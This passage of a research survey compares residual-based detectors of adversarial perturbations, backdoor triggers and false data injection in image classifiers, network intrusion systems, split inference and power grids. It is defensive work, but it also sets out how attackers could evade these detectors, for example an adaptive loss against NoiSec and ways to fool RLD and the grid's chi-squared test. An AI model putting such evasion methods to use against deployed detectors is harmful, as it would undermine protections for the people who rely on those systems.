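The autoencoder for CIFAR-10 compresses a photograph's 3,072 values into a code of 1,024, whereas MagNet's autoencoders for photographs didn't compress. The classifier then turns the residual into 256 noise features. Class probabilities would be less useful because they must add up to 1 even when the input is nearly blank, so they can't show that every feature is weak.

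A Gaussian mixture describes a cloud of points as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters. If τ is a list of noise features, its density under the mixture is

p(τ) = Σₖ πₖ N(τ; μₖ, Cₖ)

where πₖ is the share of points in cluster k, μₖ is the cluster's centre and Cₖ describes its spread. The usual anomaly score is −ln p(τ), which is high where clean residuals are rare.

Suppose there are only two features and one cluster, centred at (0.5, 0.5) with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each direction. The score then rises above its minimum by half the squared distance from the centre, with distance measured in standard deviations. A residual with features (0.6, 0.4) is half a standard deviation from the centre in each direction, which adds 0.25 to the score. A residual with features (0.5, 1.7) is six standard deviations away in one direction, which adds 18.

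Shahriar and colleagues tried several outlier detectors at this step and kept the mixture because it worked best. They probably needed attack data to make that comparison, although fitting the mixture requires none.

### Why one test might catch both attacks

An adversarial perturbation changes an image in directions to which the classifier is very sensitive, and training on poisoned images gives the classifier features that respond to the trigger. In both cases, the classifier reacts strongly to a pattern that means little to a person. Shahriar and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features. They argue that the target classifier is the best tool for finding them, because the attacker either tailored the noise to that classifier or made the classifier respond to it.

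Benign noise doesn't match the model's weights in this way. For example, a single unit might multiply four pixel values by the weights 1, −1, 1 and −1 and add the results. An attacker would choose the noise (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1), which gives a response of 0.4. The same numbers in the order (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1) give a response of 0. The unit's response therefore distinguishes two noise patterns that have the same size under every norm.

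With a trigger, the argument also requires that the pattern ends up in the residual. Suppose the trigger is a checkerboard patch of black (0) and white (1) squares, and an autoencoder perfectly restores the picture underneath. On a dark background of 0.2, the squares leave residuals of −0.2 and 0.8. On a bright background of 0.9, they leave −0.9 and 0.1. The values change, but neighbouring squares still differ by 1, so a feature that responds to the checkerboard could still respond to it in the residual. A real autoencoder has no access to the picture under the patch and may reproduce part of the patch, which would lower the contrast.

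WaNet fits the argument less well, because it warps the image instead of adding separate noise. Any part of the warp that the autoencoder doesn't reproduce appears in the residual as displaced edges. The classifier learned to recognise the warp in complete pictures, and there is no obvious reason it should recognise the displaced edges alone.

NoiSec only needs the noise features to be unusual, so the argument doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding by Zhang and colleagues that a classifier treats a single-image perturbation, given alone, much like Gaussian noise. They compared the logits for the perturbation with those for the attacked image, and NoiSec doesn't need the two to match.

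Shahriar and colleagues checked this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how much a quantity's distribution differs between two datasets. On CIFAR-10, the noise features of perturbations were distributed clearly differently from those of ordinary noise, while those of benign noise were distributed similarly. The classifier's features can therefore contain a signal that is mostly obscured in its logits.

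### A test with noise of equal size

The evaluation covers six datasets, four of which contain images: Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, the road signs of GTSRB, and chest X-rays of children, which the classifier checks for pneumonia. The other two contain spoken commands, converted into pictures of their frequencies, and WiFi signals used to recognize what a person in the room is doing. The five main attacks are FGSM, BIM, PGD, a universal perturbation and Square, which searches randomly for square-shaped changes that fool the classifier and needs only the classifier's outputs. Shahriar and colleagues made 100 adversarial samples per attack.

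NoiSec creates its benign samples by shuffling the perturbation from each malicious sample, so each attack has a counterpart with the same noise values in different places. To do well on these samples, a detector has to recognise how the noise is arranged, not just that noise has been added.

This design puts MagNet's reconstruction error at a disadvantage, because it measures the size of the residual, which the test makes equal. MagNet's low scores show that size alone is not enough, but not how well MagNet would do with ordinary clean images, where many attacks do enlarge the residual.

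The table gives the AUROC for each dataset, averaged over the five attacks. "White-box" and "black-box" describe the attacker's access to the classifier, and the black-box attacker used a substitute network. Neither attacker took the detector into account.

| Dataset | NoiSec, white-box | NoiSec, black-box | MagNet, white-box | MagNet, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
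| CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Road signs | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Spoken commands | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| WiFi activity | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| All six | 0.932 | 0.875 | 0.655 | 0.612 |

Shahriar and colleagues also ran two other detectors, which averaged between 0.55 and 0.66. NoiSec had the best score or tied for it in 59 of the 60 combinations of dataset, attack and access. The exception was the Square attack on Fashion-MNIST with white-box access, where MagNet scored 0.92 and NoiSec 0.84.

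The detectors NoiSec was compared with were not very strong, however. One of the other detectors dates from 2017, like MagNet, and the other, Manda, was designed for network intrusion detection. The comparison did not include ContraNet, which had clearly beaten MagNet in its own tests.

NoiSec's weakest result is 0.67, for black-box PGD on chest X-rays, which means an attacked scan scores higher than one with shuffled noise only about two times in three. The black-box universal perturbation on road signs gave 0.70. Results should be lower when the attacker uses a substitute network, because the perturbation then fits the substitute better than it fits the classifier that NoiSec uses to examine it.

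Many of these black-box attacks also failed to change the label. Shahriar and colleagues count them as attacks anyway, because an attacker may make several weak or badly aligned attempts before one succeeds, and the system's owner would want an early warning. Qin and colleagues ignored failed attacks in their undetected rate, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

With 100 attacked and 100 benign samples, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.04 for an AUROC of 0.93 and ±0.07 for one of 0.67. NoiSec's overall advantage over MagNet is far too large to be due to chance, but small differences between individual results could be.

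Shahriar and colleagues tested the Carlini–Wagner attack separately on CIFAR-10. NoiSec's lead over MagNet, a much older detector, narrowed to 0.04 there, with scores of 0.92 and 0.88. The researchers left this attack out of the main comparison because it takes so much computation that they consider it less practical. But its small perturbations were also the hardest for earlier residual detectors to catch.

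### What shuffling leaves out

Shuffling a perturbation destroys its fit to the classifier, but also its visible shape. Square changes whole blocks of an image, and shuffling turns those blocks into fine speckle. On CIFAR-10, MagNet's AUROC against Square was 0.35 with white-box access and 0.31 with black-box access. Both are well below chance, so MagNet usually gave the shuffled noise the higher score. This is probably because the autoencoder removes speckle but copies part of a solid block.

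A detector could therefore do well on this test by recognising any spatial pattern, malicious or not. Real benign noise often has a pattern. JPEG compression leaves a grid of small squares, a scratched lens leaves the same line on every picture, and rain leaves streaks. A convolutional classifier has many features that respond to lines and edges, so such noise might activate those features much more than speckle does. The results show that NoiSec can distinguish perturbations from scrambled copies of themselves, but not yet that it can distinguish them from the noise that cameras and weather produce.

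### An attacker who changes only the strength

In a test that Shahriar and colleagues call adaptive, the attacker runs BIM on CIFAR-10 and varies the perturbation limit from 0.0001 to 0.5, looking for a setting that fools the classifier and avoids detection. Fewer than 20% of attacks succeeded below a limit of 0.002, and all succeeded at 0.02. If pixels run from 0 to 1, 0.002 and 0.02 are about half a step and five steps on the usual scale of 255.

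For perturbations of 0.002 and above, NoiSec's AUROC was mostly above 0.90, while the competing detectors worked only within narrow ranges of perturbation size. This answers an objection to MagNet, that an attacker can keep the perturbation small enough to pass for ordinary noise. But the attacker computed every perturbation against the classifier alone, so by the standards that Carlini and colleagues set for testing defences, this attacker is unaware of the detector.

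Someone attacking NoiSec itself would look for a perturbation δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

L(x + δ, t) + λ · s(F(x + δ − A(x + δ)))

L is the classifier's loss for the attacker's chosen label t, A is the autoencoder, F is the classifier up to its penultimate layer, s is the anomaly score, and λ balances the two aims. Gradients can pass through every part of this formula, so the usual attack methods apply.

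NoiSec uses the classifier as its feature extractor F, so an attacker with full access to the classifier already has F. The autoencoder and the mixture remain secret, but an attacker could train copies of both, as Carlini and Wagner did with MagNet's autoencoders.

Such a perturbation would have to change the label when added to the image and still produce ordinary features by itself. The results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is possible, because single-image perturbations seem to form features mainly in combination with their own image. The perturbation might have to be much larger, which would make NoiSec a useful obstacle. Only an attack on the complete system can show whether it does, and NoiSec's published scores apply to attackers who don't know it is there.

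### Triggers on CIFAR-10

The backdoor tests used a single dataset, CIFAR-10, and three attacks: BadNets (which Shahriar and colleagues call BadNet), the label-consistent attack and WaNet.

| Attack | Trigger | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Triggers that worked (%) | NoiSec's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Checkerboard in one corner | 76.81 | Almost 100 | 0.98 |
| Label-consistent | Checkerboards in four corners | 92 | 78 | 0.88 |
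| WaNet | Slight warp | 92 | 99 | 0.95 |

The BadNet classifier is a poor example of a hidden backdoor because its accuracy on clean images is about 15 percentage points below that of the other two classifiers. A customer who tested it would probably reject it. In the original BadNets experiments, the backdoor hardly affected accuracy on clean digits, so something probably went wrong in training here. A classifier with a well-hidden backdoor might respond differently to residuals.

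A more serious problem is that the backdoor tests used a different kind of benign sample. The benign samples in the adversarial tests contained shuffled perturbations, but in the backdoor tests, Shahriar and colleagues compared 1,000 triggered images with 1,000 images containing Gaussian noise. They explain that backdoored classifiers are "hypersensitive" to benign noise that resembles the trigger. That description is reasonable, but it suggests that shuffled triggers would have caused false alarms. The backdoor tests therefore don't show that NoiSec can separate a trigger from benign noise of the same size.

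The Gaussian noise in the benign samples may also have made the comparison too easy. If the triggered images had no such noise, a detector could identify them by that difference alone. For WaNet, a fairer set of benign samples would be clean images with random warps, like those used in WaNet's training. If NoiSec scored random warps as highly as the secret trigger warp, its 0.95 would measure how well it detects warping in general.

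Another useful check would be to run NoiSec on the same triggered images using a classifier that has no backdoor. In NoiSec's theory, the trigger stands out because the classifier memorised it, so the AUROC should fall sharply. If it didn't, the detector would be responding to the patch or warp itself.

### Two detectors that rely on the trigger's strength

Shahriar and colleagues compared NoiSec with two backdoor detectors that don't use reconstruction. Both rely on the observation that an image with a trigger often keeps its predicted label under conditions that change the label of a clean image.

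*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) multiplies an image's pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 to make five brighter copies, capping the values at the maximum. It flags the image if most of the copies get the same label as the original. Brightening tends to change a clean image's label, while an image with a backdoor trigger tends to keep the attacker's label. The method needs only the classifier's labels and can work without clean data.

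Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *IBD-PSC* that multiplying the pixels can turn the area around a white trigger white as well, which makes the trigger disappear. They amplify the classifier instead of the image. They make five versions of the classifier, starting from the last layers and changing progressively more layers in each version. In each changed layer, they multiply by 1.5 the parameters that scale and shift the activations. IBD-PSC flags an image if the five versions' average confidence in the original label is above 0.9. It requires access to the classifier's weights and about 100 clean images.

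The next table gives AUROC scores on CIFAR-10, according to who ran the test.

| Detector | Tested by | BadNets | Label-consistent | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoiSec | Shahriar and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| SCALE-UP | Shahriar and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| SCALE-UP | Guo, Li and colleagues | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| SCALE-UP | Hou and colleagues | 0.96 | – | 0.67 |
| IBD-PSC | Shahriar and colleagues | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
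| IBD-PSC | Hou and colleagues | 1.00 | – | 0.98 |

NoiSec comes first on two of the three attacks in the tests by Shahriar and colleagues, but on none when compared with the scores that its competitors' designers obtained. SCALE-UP's score on WaNet ranges from 0.67 to 0.93 across three teams' tests, a wider spread than most of the gaps between detectors. Each team trained its own backdoored classifiers and chose its own benign images, so the table can't establish a ranking. It does show that NoiSec is competitive with specialised backdoor detectors, even though it also catches adversarial perturbations.

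Both competitors, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC, have been tested against backdoors trained to evade them. Guo, Li and colleagues added a penalty to training so that brightened triggers would lose their effect, and SCALE-UP's AUROC fell to 0.467. However, a little random noise often stopped the resulting trigger from working. Hou and colleagues trained backdoored classifiers to keep labelling clean images correctly after amplification. Against these classifiers, IBD-PSC's lowest AUROC was 0.819, on WaNet. NoiSec's tests used triggers from standard attacks that were not designed to evade it.

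Hou and colleagues also report false alarms by class. In the WaNet test, IBD-PSC flagged 69% of clean images from the attacker's target class, but only 8% of those from other classes. SCALE-UP flagged 77% and 28%, respectively. If the attacker's label is "truck", a detector can easily mistake a real truck for a triggered picture, because the classifier gives both the same label and may keep it in both cases. An overall AUROC can hide this problem because the target class, one of ten, makes up only a tenth of the clean images. NoiSec might raise fewer false alarms on real trucks because it removes most of the truck before it examines the noise, but checking this would require results for each class.

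### The clean data the defender needs

NoiSec assumes that the defender has trustworthy clean data. If some of that data contains the trigger, the autoencoder can fail, and so can the mixture, which may treat the trigger's noise features as normal.

NoiSec's threat model requires only a small clean dataset, but in the experiments Shahriar and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the full training set, which for CIFAR-10 is 50,000 images. A defender with that many clean, labelled images could train a new classifier and avoid the backdoor. NoiSec makes more sense if the clean images have no labels, or if retraining the classifier would take too much compute. If trained on only a few hundred images, the autoencoder would probably leave more of each picture in the residual, so the noise features would reflect the picture as well as the noise.

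### How many alarms are real

*NoiSec* (Shahriar et al., 2024), the first version of the work, reports high detection rates with a false positive rate of at most 1%. Even at that rate, most alarms are false when attacks are rare. If one input in 1,000 is malicious and the detector catches 90% of attacks, 100,000 inputs produce 90 real alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of alarms are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

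A test with 100 benign samples can't establish a false alarm rate as low as 0.09%. Even if the detector flagged none of them, the true rate could be as high as 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.09% would take about 3,300 benign samples with no false alarms.

A service can make better use of a detector by counting alarms per user. If false alarms occur independently at a rate of 1%, an honest user who submits ten inputs has a 0.4% chance of causing two or more. An attacker who submits ten malicious inputs would almost certainly cause several. NoiSec's ability to flag failed attempts is therefore more valuable than its score on single inputs indicates. But false alarms are often not independent. For example, a user with a dirty lens sends the same noise with every picture.

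### Other detectors for both attacks

*Kill Two Birds with One Stone!* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents UniGuard as the first detector to handle adversarial and backdoor attacks together, although the first version of NoiSec had appeared a year earlier. UniGuard runs the input through the classifier and records the activations of each convolutional layer instead of computing a residual. If an attacker wants a picture of a cat labelled as a dog, its activations should resemble those of other cats in the early layers and those of dogs in the later ones. UniGuard treats this progression as a signal that changes over time, condenses it with a network designed for sequences, and flags progressions unlike those of clean inputs.

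On CIFAR-10, with a permitted false positive rate of 1%, UniGuard caught about 99% of triggered images from five backdoor attacks. For each of seven adversarial attacks, it caught at least 96% of the images that had fooled the classifier. Fu and colleagues also found that specialised detectors missed many inputs from the kind of attack they weren't designed for. TED, a recent backdoor detector, caught 51.5% of FGSM adversarial images, and NIC, which was designed for adversarial images, caught 38% of images with BadNets triggers.

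These detection rates look better than NoiSec's, but Fu and colleagues didn't compare UniGuard with NoiSec. They also didn't test UniGuard on benign samples with noise of the same size as the attack, so we don't know how often it would flag a harmless but grainy photograph.

Fu and colleagues tested robustness more strictly than NoiSec did, because their attacker tried to keep UniGuard's internal summary of the attacked input close to that of the clean one. UniGuard still caught 89% of triggered images and 87% of adversarial ones, while flagging about 8% of clean inputs. Trying to evade UniGuard also reduced the share of adversarial attacks that succeeded from 85% to 16%. However, they tried only one backdoor attack and one adversarial attack in this way, so a better attack might do more damage.

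*DADet* (Yu, 2025) also detects both adversarial and backdoor attacks, but on image-to-image diffusion models. When the input image contains a perturbation or trigger, the model's early predictions deviate from the correct result, and predictions from different random starting points become too similar.

### Shuffling the residual itself

Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, who designed NoiSec, criticize it in *Noise, Why Can't You Bend?* (2026) for relying on strong assumptions about benign noise, for example that the noise is Gaussian. Before deployment, the mixture learns what clean noise features look like, so a new kind of harmless noise can look like an attack.

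Their replacement, NoiFi, shuffles each input's residual several times, runs the original and shuffled residuals through the target classifier, and compares their features. It does not need a mixture fitted in advance. Shuffled benign noise is still benign noise, so its features should stay close to the original's. Shuffling an attacker's perturbation breaks up the pattern the classifier responds to, so the features should change much more. In the four-pixel example above, the attacker's noise gives a response of 0.4, while four of its six possible arrangements give 0. NoiFi bases detection on the same shuffling that NoiSec's designers used to create benign samples.

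Shahriar and colleagues developed NoiFi for WiFi sensing, where an attacker might make the system mistake one gesture for another and open a door. NoiFi's AUROC ranged from 0.93 to 1.00, and each check took about 10 milliseconds. The team also tested benign noise that was sparse or concentrated in short bursts, and they report that detection remained consistent. These tests cover some of what NoiSec's evaluation left out. NoiFi still requires clean data and a denoising autoencoder, and its threat model covers adversarial perturbations but not backdoors.

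Photographs may be harder for NoiFi. An autoencoder's errors on a clean photograph follow the outlines of the objects, so even a harmless residual has a shape that shuffling destroys. If the classifier responds to those outlines, shuffling will change its features, as it does for an attack. Whether NoiFi works on a given kind of data therefore depends on how much of the original content the autoencoder leaves in the residual.

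## Residual detectors for network traffic, noisy channels and patches

NoiSec and NoiFi use the target classifier to interpret the residual. A defender can also examine the residual directly if they know where an attack is likely to appear or what ordinary noise looks like. For example, a patch trigger leaves its error in one small area, while interference on a radio link produces a few very large errors in random places. These detectors are usually simple and fast, but they depend heavily on that knowledge being right.

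### Searching an image for its worst area

Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDetect*, designed a detector for patch triggers in military images. The defender wants to train a model that finds and labels vehicles in photographs, and some of the training images come from public sources. An attacker has poisoned some of these with a patch and false labels, as in BadNets. AutoDetect checks the images before training, so it needs no access to the model:

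1. An autoencoder reconstructs the image. It was trained on MS COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs.
2. AutoDetect averages the reconstruction error over every square of 25 by 25 pixels, called a slice.
3. It takes the largest of these averages.
4. It flags the image if this value lies in the upper tail of a normal distribution fitted to the slice errors of clean images.

Using slices prevents a small patch's error from being diluted by the rest of the image. The images are 320 by 320 pixels, so a patch 25 pixels wide covers only 0.6% of the area. If the average error per pixel is 0.01 in clean areas and 0.05 in the patch, the patch raises the whole-image average only from 0.01 to 0.0102, but the slice that covers the patch averages 0.05.

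The table gives AUROC scores for patches 25 pixels wide. Liezenga and colleagues collected the vehicle images, a small set of tanks, military trucks and civilian cars. VOC2007 is another public collection.

| Detector | MS COCO | Vehicle images | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.941 | 0.970 |
| TRACE | 0.924 | – | 0.939 |
| PAD | 0.633 | 0.902 | 0.725 |
| PaDiM | 0.637 | 0.538 | 0.555 |

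TRACE needs the trained model and looks for predictions that stay unusually consistent when the background changes. Its scores come from tests run by its own designers. PAD locates and removes patches, and PaDiM looks for defects in factory products. Three other factory-inspection methods scored about 0.5 on MS COCO, probably because photographs of everyday scenes vary much more than those of a single product.

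Each test image appeared once with the patch and once without, so a detector couldn't score well by recognising the type of scene. But the slices were exactly as wide as the patches, which helped AutoDetect a great deal. On MS COCO, its AUROC changed with the width of the patch as follows:

| Slice width | Patch 10 | Patch 15 | Patch 20 | Patch 25 | Patch 30 | Patch 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
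| 15 pixels | 0.508 | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.853 | 0.884 | 0.927 |
| 25 pixels | 0.503 | 0.527 | 0.802 | 0.965 | 0.938 | 0.951 |

A patch 10 pixels wide covers only 16% of a 25-pixel slice, so clean pixels dominate the average. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches matter, because they may be too small to poison a model, but their attack tests don't clearly support this. When 30% of the training images were poisoned, the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate of any size against one of the two models, at 39.4%. But the false labels, rather than the patch, may have caused many of these errors, since the poisoned models also mislabelled many clean images.

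AutoDetect takes the largest error among an image's nearly 88,000 overlapping slices and compares it with a distribution of individual slice errors. A threshold at the 95th percentile of that distribution therefore doesn't mean that 5% of clean images will raise an alarm, and the defender has to measure that rate separately.

AutoDetect requires the defender to supply only a little clean data. For the vehicle images, Liezenga and colleagues fitted the normal distribution to 99 clean pictures, few enough for a person to check by hand. They inserted all the patches digitally, so the tests don't show whether AutoDetect would catch a printed patch on a real tank.

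### Measuring the share of error in packet timing

Some parts of network traffic are much easier to alter than others, so the defender can guess where to look. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) protects an intrusion detection system that is itself an autoencoder. The system works like MagNet's error detector, so malicious traffic must leave a small residual to pass as normal.

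PANDA, an existing attack, turns traffic into images so that it can use methods developed for them. Each packet becomes a row of 235 bits, which encode the time since the previous packet, the addresses, the ports and the packet's length. A window of 235 packets makes a square image. PANDA applies FGSM only to the first 32 columns, which contain the timing, because changing an address could stop the malicious traffic from working, while small changes in timing usually don't.

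The Residual Localisation Detector (RLD) adds up the absolute residual in the timing columns and divides it by the total:

S = error in the timing columns / error in all columns

If the timing columns account for 30 of 40 units of error, S is 0.75. If all the autoencoder's errors double, the timing columns account for 60 of 80 units, and S is still 0.75. S depends on where the error falls, not on how large it is. Error spread evenly over the image would give an S of 32/235, or about 0.136. RLD flags a window if S is at least 0.160.

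Bunzel and Siwakoti tested RLD on UQ-IoT, a dataset of traffic from household devices such as cameras, televisions and smart speakers. RLD flagged two of 39,058 unaltered windows and missed 111 (0.3%) of the 39,058 windows that PANDA had altered. On cameras, the average score was about 0.037 for unaltered traffic and 0.32 for altered traffic. The scores were much closer for ARP spoofing, in which an attacker impersonates another device on the local network, at about 0.12 and 0.19.

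On one smart light bulb, RLD caught only 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered attempts to identify the services running on it. RLD missed only 111 windows in total, so these recordings must have been short, and they hardly affect the overall result.

The companion detector, Feature-Space Perturbation Consistency (FPC), uses only timing. It trains a small autoencoder on the timing bits of clean traffic and flags a window if the average error exceeds the 99th percentile for clean windows. FPC caught 1,323 of 1,342 altered windows and flagged one of 1,342 clean ones.

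These results are nearly perfect, but the attacks were not very realistic. RLD examined altered images that were still in the computer's memory. Each bit is either 0 or 1, and the perturbation had a size of 0.5, so any changed bit became 0.5, a value no real packet can contain. A program that looked for such values would have caught every altered window.

When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the altered traffic as real packets, the packet times had to be whole microseconds and in the right order, and most of the perturbation's effect disappeared. They tested FPC on these saved packets, which is a harder test for the detector. But the intrusion detection system gave the saved packets almost the same scores as the original malicious traffic, so the attack had largely failed before they ran FPC.

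The direction of the attack is also unclear. The paper's formula adds the gradient of the reconstruction error, which should increase the error, but evading the intrusion detection system requires a smaller error. This may be a misprint. If it isn't, RLD scored well against an attack that increased the error in the timing columns, and an attack that reduced it might also lower S.

Both detectors require the defender to know which fields an attacker will alter. Bunzel and Siwakoti acknowledge that an attacker could evade them by altering other fields. Extra error in those fields would lower RLD's score. In the example above, adding 160 units of error outside the timing columns would reduce S from 30/40 to 30/200, or 0.15, below the threshold. But it would also raise the total error, which the intrusion detection system monitors. Together, the two tests might restrict an attacker more than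 either alone, but nobody has tried to evade both.

### Allowing for noise in a channel

The location of the error is less useful when harmless noise can fall anywhere. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (Yousefi and Debroy, 2026) studies classifiers split between two machines. A small device such as a camera runs the first layers and sends the resulting activations, called features, to a server that runs the rest. The connection adds noise to the features, and an attacker may intercept and replace them. The defender's autoencoder therefore reconstructs the features instead of the picture.

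The attacker trains a variational autoencoder on intercepted features. They encode the features of a real image, move the code partway towards a different code, and decode the result. The decoded features resemble genuine ones, but the server mislabels them.

Yousefi and Debroy assume that the channel noise is impulsive, meaning that most features arrive intact and a few have very large errors. Noise they call severe lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 0.57 percentage points. But in one test, the noise raised the false positive rate of a simple reconstruction-based detector from 0.4% to 30.1%.

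Their own detector calculates four numbers for each input:

- **Reconstruction error:** here, the sum of the squared residuals.
- **Latent shift:** the distance between the autoencoder's internal code for the input and the code expected for benign features.
- **Residual median:** the middle value of the absolute residual.
- **Median absolute deviation (MAD):** the typical distance of the residual's values from their median.

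If R is the list of absolute residuals, the last of these is

MAD = median( |Rᵢ − median(R)| )

Suppose R is (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5). The median is 0.3, the distances from it are (0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2), and their median, the MAD, is 0.1. If a burst of noise changes the last value to 50, the sum of squares rises from 0.55 to about 2,500, but the median and the MAD stay the same. An attack that rebuilds all the features should affect many values, and so change the median and the MAD as well.

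The detector gives all four numbers to a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around benign examples and flags anything outside it. The detector skips the common statistical step of dividing the residual by the MAD to put values on the same scale.

The table shows how much the median and the MAD add. The AUROC scores are averages over five attack strengths for a VGG19 classifier split after layer 20.

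| Noise level | Chance that a feature is corrupted (%) | First two numbers only | All four numbers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Severe | 10 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Extreme | 15 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.05 |

Both the benign and the attacked features passed through the noisy channel, so the detector couldn't succeed just by noticing noise.

The gain almost disappears under extreme noise, which is surprising because the MAD should tolerate corruption of up to half the values. The likely reason is that a huge error in one feature distorts the internal code, which the decoder uses to reconstruct every feature. The residual can then be large even in features the channel did not corrupt, and the MAD does not protect against that.

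The split point affects detection more than the noise level does. With severe noise and a strong attack, the AUROC was at least 0.99 when the classifier was split after layer 12, 16 or 18, but only 0.56 after layer 20. Yousefi and Debroy explain that attacks on deeper layers produce features that look more like benign ones. The noise-aware numbers don't help every classifier. For MobileNet split after layer 50, the AUROC under severe noise was 0.93 with or without them.

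To calibrate the detector, the defender must collect features with typical channel noise during a period without attacks. They also need to know that the noise affects only a few features at a time. Steady noise on every feature would raise the median and the MAD for harmless inputs, making these statistics less useful for spotting an attack. The attacker in these tests had no access to the detector.

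### False data that obey the laws of physics

Defenders of an electricity grid can reconstruct its data unusually well because the measurements must obey known physical laws. The control centre receives more readings of power and voltage than it needs to determine the state of the grid. It finds the state that best fits the readings, calculates what the meters should have shown and subtracts this from the actual readings to get the residuals. The standard chi-squared test divides each squared residual by the usual variance of that meter's noise, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is too high.

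Even this residual can miss an attack. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified model of the grid. When three substations are connected in a triangle by identical lines, the flow from 1 to 3 in this model must equal the flow from 1 to 2 plus the flow from 2 to 3. Readings of 8, 5 and 3 fit this rule. If an attacker changes only the 5 to a 6, the readings no longer fit and leave a residual. If the attacker changes all three to 10, 6 and 4, the readings match another possible state of the grid, so the test doesn't detect the attack.

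The argument goes back to *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009). At least in the simplified model, the attack leaves the residual unchanged, like a perturbation along the surface an autoencoder has learned.

*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) extends the argument to the nonlinear equations of alternating current. The size of the residual measures how far the readings are from the nearest physically possible ones, so it can't distinguish the grid's true state from a false but possible one, however the attacker found the false data. In the paper's experiments, the attacker didn't know the properties of the power lines and relied on past measurements and the general form of the equations.

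With thresholds that flag 5% of clean readings, the chi-squared test missed 92.4% to 97.0% of these attacks, depending on their size. A detector that flagged 5% of readings at random would miss 95%. An autoencoder detector missed 94.6% to 98.4%, more than the chi-squared test at every attack size.

An ordinary autoencoder has the same limit, because it can reproduce a false but plausible state as easily as a true one. It also has to approximate the physical equations, which the chi-squared test uses directly. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that an autoencoder showed no detectable response to their attack on a small test grid, although it did better on larger grids.

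An attacker who works from past data will usually make small errors, and a defender can look for these. Li and colleagues monitor combinations of sensor readings that normally stay almost constant. Their detector worked until the sensor noise reached about twice the level in their main tests. Beyond that, none of the methods could reliably tell the attacks from normal variation.

### Residuals that are too small

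Too little noise can also reveal false data. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) studies attackers who replace real meter readings with ones generated by a neural network. A network trained to minimise squared error tends to produce the average of the readings that could occur in a given situation. Random meter noise mostly cancels out in that average, so the generated readings fit the physical equations more closely than real readings do.

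On a standard test grid with 14 nodes, the median of the chi-squared statistic was 40.2 for real readings and between 1.9 and 10.0 for generated ones. The usual test flags only high values and caught at most 5% of the attacks. Liu and colleagues added a lower threshold, so that the test flags both the lowest and the highest 2.5% of normal values. This caught 89% to 99% of the attacks on two grids, with a false positive rate of about 4%. MagNet's error detector, which also flags only large residuals, would miss such inputs.

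The lower threshold probably wouldn't catch the attack by Xiao and Weng, which adds a calculated change to the real readings and so keeps their noise. An attacker who generates all the readings could also add artificial noise of the right size. Liu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the detector. In one set of tests, the detection rate fell from 99.8% with independent Gaussian noise to 70.4% with noise that was correlated between meters.

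A defender can change the grid instead of improving the test. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) describes devices that adjust a line's reactance, a property that affects how power divides between lines. In the triangle above, halving the reactance between substations 1 and 2 changes the rule. The flow from 1 to 3 must now equal half the flow from 1 to 2 plus the flow from 2 to 3. The attack adds 2 to the 1-to-3 reading and 1 to each of the other two, and these additions fitted the old rule. Under the new rule, the 1-to-3 reading should have risen by only 1.5, so the attack becomes visible. But an attacker who observes several such changes may learn to predict the grid's new behaviour.

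### What the defender has to know beforehand

| Method | What the defender needs | What must be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | A small set of clean images and a trained autoencoder | The patch is not much smaller than a slice and is hard to reconstruct |
| RLD | An autoencoder for normal traffic and a suitable threshold | The attack increases the share of error in the timing columns |
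| Yousefi and Debroy's detector | Features from a period with channel noise but no attacks | The noise affects few features at a time |
| Chi-squared test | The grid's equations and the noise level of each meter | The false readings break the equations |

An attacker can choose the size of a patch or which packet fields to alter, so AutoDetect and RLD become less reliable once the attacker knows about them. Channel noise is a safer basis for a detector because it normally comes from the surroundings, and the defender can remeasure it when conditions change. But an attacker close enough to intercept a radio signal may also be able to jam it. Raising the noise from moderate to extreme would bring Yousefi and Debroy's detector close to chance in the layer-20 test, while lowering the classifier's accuracy by only about eight percentage points.
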